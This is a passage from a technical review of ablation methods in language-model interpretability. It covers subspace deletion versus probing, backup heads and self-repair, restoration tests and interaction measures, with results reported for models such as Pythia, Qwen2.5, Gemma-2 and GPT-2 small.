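3. Continue until no new probe beats chance, or until the number of directions reaches a limit.

Jiang then deleted all the collected directions together while the model ran, and did the same with random subspaces of equal rank. If a is the intact accuracy, a′ the accuracy after deletion and c the accuracy of guessing, the relative drop is

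(a − a′) / (a − c)

On parity and permutations, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting random subspaces caused a relative drop of at most 0.04. The models had seemed to depend very little on these representations when Jiang deleted one direction at a time.

Two features of the experiment limit what this contrast shows. In most of these models, the deletion came after the last layer, where only the output head remains. Apart from a normalisation, that head is a linear probe, so it is unlikely to recover an answer that no linear probe can recover. Parity is also a single bit, and deleting 100 random dimensions out of 128 leaves a direction with an average of 28/128, or 22 per cent, of its squared length, which may be enough to tell odd from even. The random control could therefore be harmless however the model encodes parity.

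In one training run of Mamba on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent, but the model still solved the task. This is odd because only the output head was left to read the answer. The probes may have missed something that the head could read, or the normalisation may have turned a nonlinear code into a linear one. Either way, chance accuracy from a probe doesn't prove that the information is gone.

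Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia-160M, whose stream is 768 wide, and deleted up to 256 directions. On parity, the relative drop averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across four runs, compared with 0.024 for random subspaces. On the bracket task, deleting random subspaces produced a relative drop of 0.418. Nesting depth has eleven possible values, so the model has to make finer distinctions than on parity, and deleting any third of the stream lowers its performance more. A large drop on the bracket task is therefore much weaker evidence about the directions the probes found than one on parity.

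Across the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit. Jiang therefore reads the drops as lower bounds on what complete erasure would cost. That would follow if all the damage came from losing the label, but 256 directions may contain much else that the model needs. The random subspaces matched their number and not their variance. (Jiang did match variance for single directions, and those controls did almost no damage.)

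The layer where a probe works best may also be the wrong place to delete its direction. On the bracket task in Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Language after its subspace is gone

*Beyond Accuracy* finds the same gap between old and retrained probes that identify a text's language. One of its methods averages each model's activations over maths problems in each of eleven languages, then takes the directions that separate the averages. In three of the four models, deleting ten of these directions cut the accuracy of a probe trained beforehand to between 24 and 36 per cent. Retrained probes still identified the language almost perfectly. Deleting the top principal components, which are computed without language labels, also greatly reduced the old probes' accuracy in those three models. An old probe's failure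 therefore isn't good evidence that the deleted directions are specific to language.

Ten directions are enough to hold every difference among eleven averages, so by the argument above the retrained probes should have failed. They probably succeeded because the directions came from one set of maths problems and the probes used another. If the averages for the new problems also differ slightly along other directions, a probe with thousands of coordinates can find those differences. Researchers therefore need to check an erasure on texts they didn't use to compute it.

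These probe tests treated each layer separately, without passing the edited activations on to later layers, so they can't show whether the model uses the surviving information. The same study therefore edited the language subspace while Qwen2.5-7B solved maths problems in eleven languages. The table shows which edit produced the most correct answers and which produced the most answers that were both correct and in the language of the problem.

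| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Removing the ten directions raised accuracy (first column), but the model then gave about a fifth of its answers in the wrong language. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English ones, without editing any activations, also raised accuracy and made the model switch languages. The gain from the edit may therefore come from the switch, rather than from removing language-specific noise that interferes with reasoning. The one-direction edit looks better, but its gain of 1.6 points was the best of 37 configurations, so it needs testing on new problems.

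### Readable information that the model may not use

A deletion can also be harmless because the model doesn't use the information, even though a probe can read it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* makes this claim about nesting depth and the distance between brackets. For distance, the negligible effect described earlier holds only when the deleted subspace is small. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on widely separated pairs of brackets.

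| Directions deleted, of 64 | Distance-probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

The random control makes the harmless result for eight directions more persuasive. This model can't lose just any eight dimensions without damage, so general robustness doesn't explain the result.

But the experimenters trained the probes on the stream after the last block. If they also deleted the directions there, as seems likely, attention had already found the matching bracket and the model needed only the type of bracket to close. The deletion therefore couldn't show whether an earlier step had used depth or distance. The probe could also barely read distance before the deletion. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than if it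 had always predicted the average.

Removing the same directions from queries and keys has a large effect, which fits the idea that attention uses this information to weight token positions. Removing random directions from the queries and keys as a control would show how much of that effect depends on these particular directions.

Masking gave the clearest result. At a closing bracket, the model's second layer normally attends almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. This locates a step of the computation in an attention pattern, not in a subspace of the residual stream. The task doesn't determine which layer performs this step, since a model trained from another random seed did the matching in its first layer.

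### Different subspaces, the same loss

Deleting two quite different subspaces can destroy the same property. Suppose the stream is

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

where s stays nearly constant over a passage and n is much larger noise that changes at every token. A later layer can recover s by computing x₁ − x₂. Deleting x₁ leaves only noise, and deleting x₂ leaves s buried in noise. The two directions are perpendicular, yet deleting either one has almost the same effect, because the model needs both to recover s.

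A preliminary experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with a 2,304-dimensional residual stream, measured the timescale of different directions. A direction's timescale is the number of tokens before the activation along it stops correlating with its earlier values. At least 90% of random directions and at least 90% of principal components had a timescale of one token. Among directions chosen for their persistence, the top tenth had timescales of 17 tokens or more. Shuffling the tokens within each document lowered that 17-token cutoff to one.

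The experimenter then deleted directions and measured how much persistence remained along slow directions fitted on separate documents. Deleting the slow directions removed nearly all of the persistence, and so did deleting the same number of top principal components. Deleting 256 random directions barely changed it.

The two sets overlap only modestly. On average, the 31 slowest directions have 9 per cent of their squared length in the space of the top 31 principal components and 52 per cent in the space of the top 256. For random directions, the expected figures are 1.3 and 11 per cent. The proposed explanation, which resembles the example with s and n, is that each principal component changes quickly on its own but certain combinations of many components change slowly. Deleting enough of the components would then destroy the slow combinations.

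However, the overlap figures cover only those 31 directions, a subset of the slow directions in the deletion test, so the sets that destroyed persistence may overlap more than that. The experimenter also worked only on stored activations and didn't run the rest of the model, so the result shows what later layers could no longer read along these directions, but not whether the model would predict text any worse.

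### Later layers respond to the deletion

In a running model, later layers may also change their output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred token, and how much that score fell when they replaced the output with one from another prompt.

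For most prompts and layers, the replacement had a smaller effect, even though we would expect its effect to be at least as large, since it can also deprive later layers of something they need. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the token's score much more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some feed-forward blocks that normally lower the score also lowered it less. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the response.

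Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the compensation on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Removing the three attention heads that copy the correct name lowered that name's lead in score over the competing name only from 2.57 to 2.29, which changed the odds from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

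Gong and colleagues look for such backups by comparing the effect of removing a head from the intact model with the effect of removing it after the main heads have been removed. A large increase suggests a backup. This comparison ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Rescaling doesn't explain the result, because holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983. The result did depend on which heads were removed first, and the AUROC fell to about 0.40 when they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

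The evidence for other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also removed whole heads rather than subspaces. Researchers could apply the same comparison to subspaces, but they would first need a list of candidate backups.

### Repair or release

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" usually doesn't involve anything switching on after the damage. Suppose an early component adds 4 to a score, and a later one always subtracts a quarter of what the early one adds. The total is 4 − 1 = 3. Deleting the early component reduces the total to 0, so the measured damage is 3 instead of 4. The later component's contribution rises from −1 to 0, which looks like compensation, but the component follows the same rule throughout.

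They tested this in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' activity, they moved it gradually from its value on the original statement (λ = 1) to its value on the opposite statement (λ = −1). They fitted the contribution of each later component with a straight line:

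E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative slope γ means that the component contributes more as the original signal weakens. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads followed a line, all with negative slopes.

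This is good evidence for a steady, proportional response in these tests, but it doesn't rule out backups. A component can have a negative slope and still support the answer by itself. For example, the direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured would fit the line 1.68 − 1.11λ, where λ is 1 for the intact model and 0 after the removal, although any two points fit some line. The true/false experiments also used components chosen because they write words related to truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

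To tell whether a later component only cancels the early component's signal or is a backup for it, we can delete the later component after deleting the early one. The damage grows if the later component is a backup, but not if it only cancels the signal. Freezing the later component doesn't distinguish the two cases, because holding a canceller's output at −1 would also lower the score.

Layers can partly cancel each other's outputs even when nothing has been deleted. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. For comparison, two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of magnitude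 about 0.016. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and developed during training.

If two successive outputs each have length 10 and their cosine is −0.2, the later one cancels 2 units of the earlier one. Patrawala and colleagues report that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the size of the previous output. Deleting that output would then shrink the correction too, making the net change smaller than the deletion alone would cause. But they didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup heads.

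Because of all these responses, the damage from a deletion is a poor estimate of what the deleted part contributes in the intact model. The same problem affects subspaces, as Guda's experiment shows: later layers returned the scrambled directions almost to their original orientation.

### Putting part of the deletion back

A restoration test deletes a large part of the model's state and then returns one piece with its original value. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, ran such a test on a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams instead of one. They zeroed two streams at one layer, then restored one of them. They measured recovery as

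1 − KL(one stream restored) / KL(both deleted)

where KL is the divergence from the intact model's predictions. Averaged over layers, restoring one stream recovered between 58 and 84 per cent of the damage, depending on the pair.

The two recoveries for each pair of streams total 138 to 155 per cent, which is only weak evidence that the streams are redundant. The total would be 100 if the damage from the two deletions added up, but for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores. Suppose deleting either stream shifts the scores by one unit in the same direction. Deleting both shifts them by two units and produces four times the divergence of deleting one. Restoring either stream then recovers 75 per cent, for a total of 150, although neither stream duplicates the other. The changes in this experiment may be too large for the approximation to be accurate.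 Differences within a pair are easier to interpret. With streams 0 and 1 deleted, for example, restoring stream 0 recovered 84 per cent and restoring stream 1 recovered 59.

The bracket study gave the model a wrong opening bracket, then restored the whole original stream vector at the closing bracket. Restoring it before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring it afterwards recovered the right answer every time. The study notes that the full recovery follows from the architecture, because all later computation at that position then receives its original input. The lack of any earlier recovery is more informative, since it shows that the information had not yet reached that position. But restoring the whole vector can't show which of its directions hold the information.

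### Damage to something that many abilities share

When a deletion destroys an ability, it may have removed something that many computations need. Suppose the model's score for continuing in French is g × f and its score for an addition problem is g × a, where g is a number in the stream that sets the strength of both. Setting g to zero destroys both abilities, so a researcher who tested only French text would wrongly locate the French ability in g, which contains no information about French. The attention sink in LLaMA-2 is a real example, because many heads depend on it whatever the text is about.

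If g is the same on every text, replacing it with its mean restores both abilities, which exposes the mistake. Mean ablation is less useful when the shared signal varies. For instance, the value along a direction that encodes token position changes from token to token, and many computations may need it. Fixing that value at its average could ruin French, arithmetic and copying.

The better check is to test unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, after the same deletion. Even if only French fails, it may just be the more fragile ability, so it helps to find another subspace whose deletion harms arithmetic but not French. A deletion can also activate a dormant pathway, as in the (c, 0) example, and that could damage one ability while sparing the rest.

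### Combining the tests

The toy models show why single deletions aren't enough. The table compares three ways of storing s in two directions and shows whether a later layer that relies on s still works after a deletion.

| How the model stores s | Delete x₁ | Delete x₂ | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In x₁ alone | Fails | Works | Fails |
| One copy in each | Works | Works | Fails |
| As the difference x₁ − x₂ | Fails | Fails | Fails |

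If D(S) is the damage from deleting S, the interaction between S and another subspace T is

D(S and T) − D(S) − D(T)

If a failure counts as 1, this gives 0, 1 and −1 for the three rows. A positive value suggests that S and T can substitute for each other, and a negative value suggests that they work only together. Measuring the damage with KL divergence can make the value positive even when the changes in the token scores add up, so the difference between the scores of two relevant tokens is a safer measure. Nobody can test every T, but a natural candidate is the direction found by a probe refitted after deleting S, because the model could still read the information from it.

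To measure how later layers respond, a researcher can repeat the deletion while holding the outputs of all later blocks at the values they had before it. This second run gives only the direct effect of S on the final scores, and the difference between the two runs shows how much the later blocks add to the damage or offset it.

Joint deletions and frozen runs can reveal a backup, but showing that S is sufficient takes a restoration or a keep-only test. In the French example, a researcher could delete a large subspace that contains S, check that the model fails at French, and then restore only S. If the model recovers, and restoring other parts of the same rank and size doesn't help, that is good evidence that S is sufficient. A stricter test is to copy the activation's component in S from a run on French text into a run on English text, as in distributed alignment search.

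A keep-only test, which removes everything outside S, is harder to pass because it also removes the sink and whatever else the model needs to function. A failure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher replaces the removed part with averages and leaves the first token alone. In the bracket study, removing the probe-aligned part of the queries and keys disrupted attention to the matching bracket, and so did keeping only that part. Those directions therefore seem necessary for the attention pattern but not sufficient.

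Despite these problems, ablation can test whether the model's own computation depends on a subspace, which a probe can't. If the model still handles French after S is removed at every layer and position, it can process those texts without S, however accurately a probe reads the language from S. That may be all an engineer needs to know to make a model smaller. A surprising result also gives researchers studying how the model works a reason to run another ablation. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair because deleting a layer did less damage than they had expected from its direct contribution.
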